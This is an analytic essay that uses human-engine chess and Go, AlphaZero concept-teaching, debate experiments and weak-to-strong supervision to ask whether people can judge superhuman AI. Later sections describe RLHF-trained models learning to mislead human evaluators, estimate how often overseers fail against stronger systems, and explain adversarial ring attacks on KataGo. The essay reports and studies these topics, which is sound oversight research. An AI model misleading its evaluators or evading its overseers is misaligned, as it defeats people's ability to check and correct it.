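### From León to freestyle chess

A year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played six games in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, one of the world's best players, with a computer next to the board for each of them. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributes this to the machines cancelling out his advantage in calculation. Ten games can't prove this, but it makes sense that skill at calculation matters less when both players have a machine to do it.

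From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" tournaments, in which players could use any computers they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first. Both had ratings below 1700, and they ran their engines on three ordinary computers, but they beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov thought they won because they were good at getting their engines to look deeply into positions. He concluded that weak players using computers with a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even strong players using computers with a worse process.

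He inferred from their win that their process was better, but one tournament is weak evidence for that. Other low-rated players have done well, though. A reader commenting on *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018) calls Anson Williams one of the best centaur players and says he was rated about 1600 in ordinary chess.

Results from later tournaments are hard to interpret. Kevin Kelly reported in *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (2014) that centaurs won 53 games in a freestyle event that year and engines playing alone won 42. We can't tell from these totals which were stronger without knowing how many of each took part and whom they played.

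### Regan's comparison of freestyle teams and engines

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess statistics, examined the quality of the moves instead of the results. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. A performance is usually one entrant's games in one event, and Regan required each to include at least 100 moves. Of the computer performances, 425 came from international competitions and 424 from matches run by the testing group CEGT, which Regan split into blocks of ten games.

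He analysed the games with Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, and ranked the performances in three ways:

- **Move matching** is the percentage of moves that agreed with Stockfish's first choice.
- **Average error** is how much the moves lost on average, in pawns, according to Stockfish.
- **Scaled error** is the same, except that a mistake counts for less when one side is already ahead. Regan made this adjustment because people, and to a slightly lesser extent engines, make bigger errors in such positions.

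If the freestyle teams and the engines had been equally good, each group would have taken about half of the top places. On move matching, the freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took slightly less than half because the CEGT engines did so well.

These results can both be true because match rate and average error measure different things. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 70% of moves and loses an average of 0.2 pawns on each of the others, for an average error of 0.06 pawns per move. A second player matches only 60% but loses an average of 0.1 pawns on each of the others, so her average error is lower, at 0.04. Average error is closer to what matters in a game, since a move that Stockfish ranks second may be just as good as its first choice.

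Consulting several engines could also raise a team's matching score without improving its play. Suppose a position has two equally good moves, and every engine, including the one used as judge, picks the first 70% of the time. A single engine then agrees with the judge 58% of the time, while a team that follows the majority of three engines agrees about 61% of the time, because the majority picks the more popular move more often than a single engine does. Regan's results give some reason to suspect an effect like this. When he added computer performances from the five years after the last freestyle tournament, the freestyle teams still led on matching, even though the newer engines were stronger.

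The error measures may also be unfair to the freestyle teams because the teams had less time. The CEGT engines had three hours each for the first 60 moves, while the freestyle players had between 75 minutes and two hours and did nearly as well. But the comparison doesn't adjust for hardware, and a team with three computers has an advantage that doesn't come from its human players.

The biggest problem is that an engine judged the moves. Stockfish 4 rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did. Regan compares it to a net that can still show which of two ponds holds more particles, even though most particles slip through. This works if the engine misses about the same share of errors in both groups. But if a human found a strong move that Stockfish 4 misjudged, the study would record it as a mismatch and probably as an error, so it would miss the kind of contribution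 a human is most likely to make. Stockfish 4 replaced Rybka 3, which Regan had used in an earlier study. Many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, which could have tilted the earlier results in their favour.

### Correspondence chess

Engines have improved a lot since the freestyle tournaments, so those results may no longer hold. Correspondence chess gives more recent evidence. Its governing body, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), lets players use engines, and players in its *World Championship 30 Final* have 50 days for every ten moves. Most finals have 17 players, who each play every other player once, for a total of 136 games.

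CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, has counted the draws in the first 32 finals. These are some of them:

| Final | Years | Draws | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 of 120 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 of 136 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 101 of 136 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 120 of 136 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
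| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 88% |

The drop in the last row is misleading. Steffen Bock lost 13 of his 16 games in the 32nd final. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a member ran a couple of those losses through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so Bock's opponents probably didn't outplay him in those games. Of the 120 games he didn't play, 116 (97%) were draws.

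The American Jon Edwards won that final on tiebreak after four players finished with 9 points out of 16. All four had beaten Bock and one other player. The tiebreak gives more credit for beating someone who finishes higher, so it depended on that other player. Edwards had beaten Miroslav Michalek, who finished half a point above the players his rivals had beaten. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he admits to "considerable fortune" and says that one of his wins came from a clerical error, which would have decided the world championship if it happened in the game against Michalek.

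Ten players shared the title in the 33rd ICCF World Championship final, which ran from 2022 to 2025. A poster in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games. But *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Jouni, Williamson and Blass, 2023) mentions nine wins by the end of December 2023, after the three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov had died. The two accounts are consistent if his opponents were awarded wins in their unfinished games. A final usually has 136 games, so 126 draws would leave ten, which is also the number of joint champions. All ten may therefore have finished first because their games against Dronov were still in progress when he died.

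The same Lichess poster reported 13 draws and no wins so far in the 34th final, and 136 draws and one win in the qualifying event for 2024. These counts come from a forum rather than the ICCF, but they continue the trend in CCLA's table.

### What the human still does

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), Edwards says that strong correspondence players don't just play the engine's first choice. He gives the example of his 2017 win against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards, playing White, made a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight. He says engines rejected the move even after running for days. Its purpose was to let him give up the bishop four moves later to expose Black's king. When Edwards set up the position after that sacrifice, the engines evaluated it as winning for White.

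Edwards had written a book about this kind of sacrifice, so he knew where to look. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position a month after the game ended and played something else. Edwards found the move and the engine checked it, whereas a person reviewing a superhuman planner would have to check moves that the planner found. Edwards's win shows that a person could still come up with an idea that engines missed in 2017, but we learn little from it about how well he could have judged an idea that only the engine understood.

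Much of the human's work is deciding what the engine should examine and for how long. Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, told Nastasio that he groups possible moves by piece in a notepad, plays out the engine's suggestions, and then makes it analyse moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. He was still using a computer he had owned since 2008. Edwards has two servers that together analyse up to 16 games. He denies that better hardware explains his win, but he also blames the Russian team's poor result at the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers, which, if true, suggests that hardware matters a good deal.

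Players also choose openings to suit their opponents. Edwards closely studied his opponents' earlier games, and Morrow looks for lines that an opponent has played for years without facing a serious test. This can win games, but partly by exploiting the other human's habits, so it wouldn't necessarily help against an engine playing alone. When he played Black in the final, Edwards was content to let the computer find the draw in several games because his opponents had picked openings that made this easy.

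A person also has to choose when the engine rates several moves equally. In his 119-move game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, Edwards often had more than ten moves with the same score, even after running his engines for five days or more. He chose among them to fit his own plan of forcing one of Black's pawns forward until Black's position collapsed. It took him almost 40 moves to make the pawn advance one square. Forcing it further would have taken so long that Black could have claimed a draw under the 50-move rule, so he tried something else, and the game was drawn.

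Edwards calls this the most important and interesting game of the event, at least for him. He may have understood the position better than his engines did, but he only drew, as a player choosing at random among the moves the engine rated equal might have done. He is also less confident in the journal article than in the magazine, where he writes that a human who understands the machine can overcome it. In the journal, he writes that the new neural-network engines changed everything, and that patient manoeuvring of the kind he tried against Osipov may be the main hope left for humans.

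### Two ways to read the draws

The poster who counted the draws in *ELO rating* thinks the human no longer adds anything, and points out that the one loss in the 2024 qualifying event came from a blunder that wasn't among the engine's top five moves. Another poster offered a loss from a different event as proof that engines can still improve. Someone checked that game and found that the player had made the wrong capture, while even the weak engine on the Lichess website immediately found the right one. In these two games, the human seems to have made the team worse. But we notice such games because they ended in a loss. If a player overrode the engine and avoided a subtle problem, the game would just be another draw.

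The other reading is that even if the human helps, the results of chess games can't show it. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If an engine with days to think hardly ever makes a losing mistake, then a human-engine team that plays even better will still draw nearly every game against it. One defender of this view in the same thread argues that the human is still essential in the opening. He notes that the qualifiers still produce some wins, and thinks the finalists draw because they have reached perfect play.

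The draws don't show which reading is right, because both sides in every game had a human. If all the players add about the same amount, their contributions cancel out, whether they are large or zero. The results are more informative about differences between teams. None of the 126 games was decisive, so the true share of decisive games could still plausibly be as high as 2.4%. Even if the better team won all of those, it would score only 51.2% on average, a lead of about 8 Elo points. So the finalists are very evenly matched, but these games don't show whether an engine playing alone would have kept up with them.

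A poster in the thread suggests testing this by entering an ICCF event and playing whatever move Stockfish chooses after three minutes. He expects it would draw every game, but doesn't know anyone willing to try it. If he is right, the engine can avoid losing without human help, but the result wouldn't show whether a human helps it beat weaker opponents.

A better test would start from uneven positions. Engine tournaments already do this, because two top engines nearly always draw from the normal starting position. According to the thread, organisers look for openings where White is ahead by about one pawn and has roughly an even chance of winning. Each pair plays the opening twice, switching colours, so neither engine benefits from the head start. Centaurs could play engines this way, with equal computers and thinking time on both sides. If centaurs scored more than half the points over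 enough games, the human would be adding something.

### Teams of humans and AI outside chess

Researchers have made this kind of comparison in many other fields. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

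The average covers tasks with very different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell whether to trust the AI or themselves.

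Teams also tended to lose out when making decisions, and did better when creating something, such as a text or an image. The evidence on creative tasks is limited, since they account for only about a tenth of the results.

Choosing a chess move is a decision, and the engine is far better at it than any human, so going by these averages, a centaur should do worse than its engine. The blunders in the ICCF qualifiers fit this, but the long run of draws at the top suggests that careful players can avoid most of the damage. This may be because they can test their ideas before committing to a move. In nearly all of the experiments, the AI gave its answer and the person then made the final decision. A correspondence player who disagrees with the engine can instead enter her own move, let the engine analyze it overnight, and drop the idea if the score is bad. A wrong idea then wastes some computer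 time instead of losing the game. This protects her only as long as she trusts the engine's evaluation, so it offers little help to someone whose job is to catch the engine's mistakes.

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. If the pattern holds, having a person make the final decision will lower performance on more tasks as AI overtakes people at them. But these experiments measured average accuracy, which gives no special weight to rare, disastrous errors. Catching such errors is often the reason for having a person review a decision.

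## Can teaching, explanation or argument make people better judges?

Reviewers might catch more errors if they trained with engines, or if someone explained a proposal to them or argued against it. But a reviewer's results may improve either because she gets better at telling good moves from bad ones or because she learns what the engine likes and approves that. In the made-up example with 1,000 engine moves, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and catches none of the ten faults. She would look like an excellent judge on any test that treats the engine's choice as the right answer. Studies of how people learn from engines usually use such tests, because nobody has a better standard for ordinary positions.

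### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. Each move's grade was the win probability it lost compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then improved sharply once superhuman engines arrived in 2016 and 2017.

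The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not in their database. Before the engines arrived, these new moves were about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new ones by 1.11, so new moves became almost as good as the others. Players also began to play new moves earlier in the game.

Professionals could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising engine moves. But when Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games no longer follow any known sequence by move 21. Players also chose better moves immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

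So memorised moves can't explain the whole improvement, but players may also have learned to favour the kinds of position KataGo rates highly. Because KataGo grades the moves, this would raise their scores even in positions they had never seen. If KataGo overrates some type of position, a player will score better by overrating it too. Most of KataGo's ratings are presumably sound, since it beats everyone, so most of the improvement is probably real. Researchers could check this by grading the same moves with a strong engine of a different design.

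Like the Lichess data, these grades measure how well players find moves more directly than how well they evaluate them. Still, a professional who now plays a move she once would have rejected has presumably changed her mind about it.

### Seeing the moves and seeing the analysis

AlphaGo's games showed professionals which moves a superhuman player made. From October 2017, professionals could also run Leela Zero at home and see the win probability after any move and the replies the engine expected. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used the 19 months between the two to compare these kinds of help. They used Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals.

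The professionals' play in the first 50 moves of a game barely improved while they had only AlphaGo's moves to study, but improved clearly once they could run an engine themselves. Their play between moves 51 and 140 did not visibly improve in either period, perhaps because middlegame positions are more complicated and differ more from game to game.

Some of the professionals were doing military service when the engines came out and couldn't study with them. These players didn't improve, which makes it less likely that something else lifted everyone's play around 2017, but they probably also had less time to practise Go.

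Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn more from an AI when they can see its reasoning, though Leela Zero displays only numbers and lines of play, which are reasoning in a loose sense. Players also had more time to learn in the second period, and for the first time they could ask an engine about their own games. KataGo's main developer thinks engines help mostly by giving players fast, consistent feedback on their mistakes, and that no big change of strategy was involved. The data fit his explanation at least as well as theirs.

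Seeing an engine's analysis can change an expert's verdict. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz about a game in which he thought KataGo had missed a clever reply about 50 moves ahead. The engine's data showed that its search had found the reply. KataGo had allowed it because that line was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

How much players learn from an engine seems to depend on when they look at its answer. Morse commits himself to a theory before he checks it with KataGo, so he can be proved wrong. He might think, for example, that a different move order would gain him half a point, then find that it loses three and work out why. Weaker players, he says, tend to look at the answer straight away, and have become far too confident about which move is right because KataGo agrees with them. One average amateur says that some opening variations have disappeared at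 his level because people heard that they were bad, though the players who avoid them lack the skill to understand why.

Even the best players sometimes copy an AI's moves. In the second game of his 2026 match against KataGo, Shin Jinseo played one of the most complicated opening sequences in Go without a mistake. According to Morse, Shin had memorised KataGo's answers beforehand. This was a sensible way to win, but it means the game doesn't show how well he would have judged the sequence without them. In commentaries on his world championship games, however, Shin has called some of KataGo's recommendations errors and named the moves he thinks are correct.

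### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A professional who studies with an engine has to work out for herself what its moves have in common. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that humans don't have, then tested whether four grandmasters could learn them.

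When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its neural network produces thousands of internal numbers. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several that it had rejected. They then looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, that gave the preferred line a higher weighted total at every step. Suppose there were only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 4, 1 and 1 in a rejected one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give totals of 5 and 1, so the middle number may track something that led AlphaZero to prefer that line. Each set of weights is a candidate concept, and other positions where the same weights favour AlphaZero's preferred line serve as examples of it.

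Many candidates were useless or already familiar to humans, so the researchers filtered them twice:

- **Can another player learn it?** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. To make sure that this student didn't know the concept already, they required it to agree with the final AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the best moves. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
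- **Is it new to humans?** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's internal numbers for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

All four grandmasters had held world titles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each received three or four concepts that the others didn't get. They first tried to find the best move in about four positions per concept, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or gave them an explanation in words.

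| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, by an average of 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. The grandmasters did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two, and the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for changes that vary this much. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. It is still unlikely that they improved by luck alone, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

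What they learned is less clear. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it. After studying a dozen positions in which AlphaZero rejected the natural move, a grandmaster might start looking for unnatural ones, and this alone would raise his score. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think top players are less likely to do this because they already look for unusual ideas.

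The researchers used a control for their artificial student but not for the grandmasters. They trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less than the copy that studied a concept. Half of the grandmasters could also have studied random positions, although four people would still have been too few to settle the matter.

The experiment also asked grandmasters to find moves, whereas a reviewer only has to judge them. The 2023 version mentions players who brought up AlphaZero's move and then chose another, which means they found the move but misjudged it. Researchers could test what the grandmasters had learned by having them judge AlphaZero's moves mixed with plausible mistakes. A grandmaster who had learned the concept would accept more of the good moves and still reject the mistakes, while one who had learned to trust strange moves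 would accept more of both.

### Can anyone put move 37 into words?

At least one of AlphaZero's ideas is easy to explain. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push weakened the protection around Black's king, which let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the push, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept scored zero out of four beforehand and two out of four afterwards.

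Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. Their other example of this concept is a long plan on the opposite side of the board, and they admit that it isn't obvious what the two examples have in common. The explanation of the bishop move may therefore be correct but still miss the shared concept as AlphaZero's network represents it.

KataGo's main developer doubts that anyone could usefully explain move 37. In his view, the difficulty lies in judging the positions that follow, so an explanation would satisfy people's curiosity without teaching them anything real. He thinks professionals today may have a different feeling for such moves. If so, he would mostly credit years of practice with engines, because little of what they learned that way is conscious reasoning.

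These views are more similar than they seem. Schut and colleagues present move 37 as a prime example of knowledge that only a machine has, but they taught their grandmasters by example, much as the developer thinks people learn. If both are right, a reviewer who reads a good justification for one strange move won't become much better at judging the next. She needs to judge many examples herself and see the answer after each one.

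### What one hint is worth

Unlike teaching, help during a game doesn't require the player to learn anything. Viswanathan Anand once estimated that one yes-or-no answer per game, about whether a sacrifice is sound, could be worth 150 rating points. By the Elo formula, that would raise a player's score against an equal opponent from 50% to 70%. Magnus Carlsen has said that he would be almost invincible if someone told him once or twice in a match which of two moves was much better, or that he had a chance to win.

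Neither of them was reporting an experiment, but both asked for help with checking. They trust themselves to come up with the sacrifice but want someone else to say whether it works.

The Korean Go data show why the timing of a hint matters. The average move by a professional lost 3.5 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice, but half of all moves lost less than 1.7, so a hint on a random move would usually gain a player little. She would gain far more by asking for help on the quarter of moves that lost more than 4.5 points. To do that, she would have to suspect that her own choice was bad, which is the judgement she needs help with. Someone who knows when to offer her a hint has already done part of the checking for her.

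These figures probably overstate what a person would gain, because Leela Zero's estimates assume strong play afterwards. A player who receives a brilliant move without the follow-up may not know what to do next.

Hints can also make players look more skilled than they are. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament game, and later confessed. Over the first 50 moves, she lost an average of 1.02 percentage points per move, compared with 2.35 in the other 51 games of her career. Shin and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that their measure can detect cheating. But a player who has learned from an engine can score as well as one who is copying it, and researchers can only tell them apart by testing them without the engine.

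### Advisers who may be lying

In 2023, some members of the forum LessWrong set out to test how much advice helps when part of it, unlike an engine's evaluation, is meant to mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested the experiment. A weak chess player faces a stronger opponent with help from several advisers who play better than he does. He knows that some of them want him to lose, but not which ones.

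*Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player with one honest and two dishonest advisers faced Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com. In the second game, a player new to chess had the same mix of advisers and faced Komodo 10, which Chess.com rates at 1400.

With two honest advisers out of three, the player could follow the majority, but with only one, the two dishonest advisers can outvote the honest one every time, so he has to weigh the arguments. The setup with one honest adviser is therefore a good test of judgement, but two games are far too few. If a player would win 30% of his games without help and the advice makes no difference, he has a 49% chance of losing both games and a 9% chance of winning both. The two games also had different players and different opponents.

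A useful version would need dozens of games under each of three conditions: no advisers, only the honest adviser, and all three advisers. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much good advice helps the player, and comparing the last two would show how much of that benefit he loses because he doesn't know whom to trust.

Some participants also got confused about chess notation and the rules, which the organisers hadn't intended. One reader thought this spoiled the experiment because it no longer tested deception. Another replied that such confusion would still limit a person whose advisers might be lying. I think the second reader is right about real reviewers, who will often misunderstand honest advice. But an experiment that mixes confusion with deception can't show how much harm each does.

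Experiments with reading comprehension have had much larger samples. In these, a judge answers a question about a story that only her advisers can read in full. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that people did no better after reading a single argument for each of two answers. Longer exchanges worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported that human judges were right 84% of the time after two people had debated the answer, and 74% after hearing from one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and found that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

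Judges in these experiments lacked information, which a debater could supply by quoting the story. Someone judging a chess move already sees the whole board but lacks skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with weaker language models as the judges. On every type of task, debate beat a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Chess is closer to the latter, so the high scores from the reading experiments are probably too optimistic a guide to judging a superhuman move.

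In the more recent *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. The judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after a conversation with one. The gain was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics.

People can also become worse at judging a system's answers when it has trained on their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a language model when its answers won approval. The answers didn't become more accurate, but people working under a time limit approved wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

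### Weak judges and strong systems

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They accepted that the supervisor would make mistakes and tested whether a stronger student could learn from it without copying those mistakes. Small language models supervised larger ones, and one of the tasks was to find the best move in chess puzzles.

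They measured how much of the gap between supervisor and student the student recovered when trained on the supervisor's answers. If the supervisor solves 40% of the puzzles, and the student would solve 80% after training on correct answers but only 60% after training on the supervisor's, the student has recovered half the gap. On the chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, while students close in strength to their supervisors recovered more than 40% of it. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share than smaller students did, whereas on language tasks they recovered a larger share.

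These models are now several generations old, and the experiments involved no human judges. But the chess results are a reason not to rely on the student to correct its teacher. The researchers got better results by training a chain of models in which each supervised a slightly stronger one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, works out when such a chain helps. They had language models of different strengths play against each other in four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to get past it. From the results, they estimated that an overseer facing a system rated 400 Elo points higher in general ability would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game, 14% in the party game Mafia, 10% in spotting flaws hidden in computer code and 9% in a war game. In chess, a player rated 400 points below their opponent scores about 9%.

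Breaking a large gap into steps can help, but every step adds another chance to fail. Suppose overseeing is easier than getting past the overseer, which gives the overseer a 400-point Elo advantage. Against a system 400 points stronger, the overseer then succeeds half the time. With one intermediate system, each overseer faces a gap of only 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate systems, each of the four steps succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Without the advantage, splitting the 400-point gap into two equal steps lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

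The four estimates come from curves fitted to games between language models, so they may not hold for human overseers. They also vary a lot between tasks, even when the difference in ability is the same. An overseer's rating on general tests is therefore a poor predictor of how well she can oversee a particular task, and researchers would have to measure that for each task.

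## When do humans see an error that a superhuman player misses?

A rating is an average over many games, so a program can be hundreds of points stronger than a person and still be wrong in positions where the person is right. AlphaGo made serious mistakes in game 4 against Lee Sedol, but professionals took until the next day to work out which moves they were. Sometimes even a near-beginner can see a superhuman program's mistake at once.

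### Rings of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first version of the attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. The new attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by connecting it to another group or by capturing some of the attacker's stones, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and loses the ring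 and the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99%, often until one move before the capture.

More search helps KataGo only a little:

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None, network only | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also picked five moments when KataGo had its last chance to save the game and let it search a billion positions at each, but it chose a losing move all five times.

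The attacker played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned only a beginner's rank. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on the server. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would practically never lose. Other players have since beaten several other top engines the same way, so engines share this blind spot too.

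People don't need to be strong players to see the danger. In one typical game, the team's Go expert judged that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the moves that save the ring. A group's safety depends on its liberties, the empty points next to it. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that KataGo misses the danger because its network passes information from stone to stone around the ring without detecting when it has come full circle, and so counts the same liberties several times. A person sees that the stones form a loop and counts each liberty once.

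### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of its games against the May version at 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The win rates below are for defenders that searched 65,536 positions per move.

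- **More training on rings.** Wu had kept adding such positions, but a new attacker still won 56% of its games against KataGo's network of May 2024.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the last one.
- **A different kind of network.** They built a Go engine around a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of passing information between neighbours. It lost 78% of its games.

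The transformer result is evidence against the idea that KataGo misjudges rings only because of its type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An engine that rarely makes or attacks rings in games against itself has little chance to learn how they can be captured.

The repairs did make attacks require more computing power. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round defender, won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no reason.

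The newest network in these tests is from May 2024, so they don't show whether the KataGo of 2026 still loses to such attacks. It has presumably trained on many more rings since then. KataGo now supports transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that a transformer alone won't solve the problem.

### Fortresses in chess

A fortress is a chess position that the weaker side can hold however many extra pieces the opponent has. Leela's queen sacrifice against Stockfish led to one. In 2017, an institute founded by the mathematician Roger Penrose published an extreme example, in which White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reports the institute's claim that chess computers would normally evaluate this position as a win for Black, while an average human player should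 see that it is a draw.

Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns block one another, so only the three bishops can move. All three are confined to dark squares, and White's pawns all stand on light squares, where the bishops can't capture them. If White's king also stays on light squares, Black can't give check, and after 50 moves the game is a draw. White could capture a rook with a pawn, but that would free Black's pieces and lose the game.

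In the Penrose puzzle, an engine that looks 20 moves ahead finds Black with far more material at the end of every line, even though the position is a draw. Peter Kasinski reported in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* that the engine Komodo found the draw immediately once he removed two of the bishops, though a person can see that the extra bishops make no difference.

But engines that misjudged the position still played it correctly. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes Penrose's concession that programs such as Stockfish held the draw as White while rating Black as winning. The engine's score would have misled a reviewer who relied on it, even though the reviewer would have had no reason to reject its moves.

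In other positions, an engine's wrong score leads it to play a bad move. *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* describes a three-minute game in which Hikaru Nakamura blocked the position against Rybka, once a leading engine, and let it win material that was useless behind the blocked pawns. Rybka's score showed a winning advantage, so it made the huge mistake of giving up a pawn to avoid a draw under the 50-move rule.

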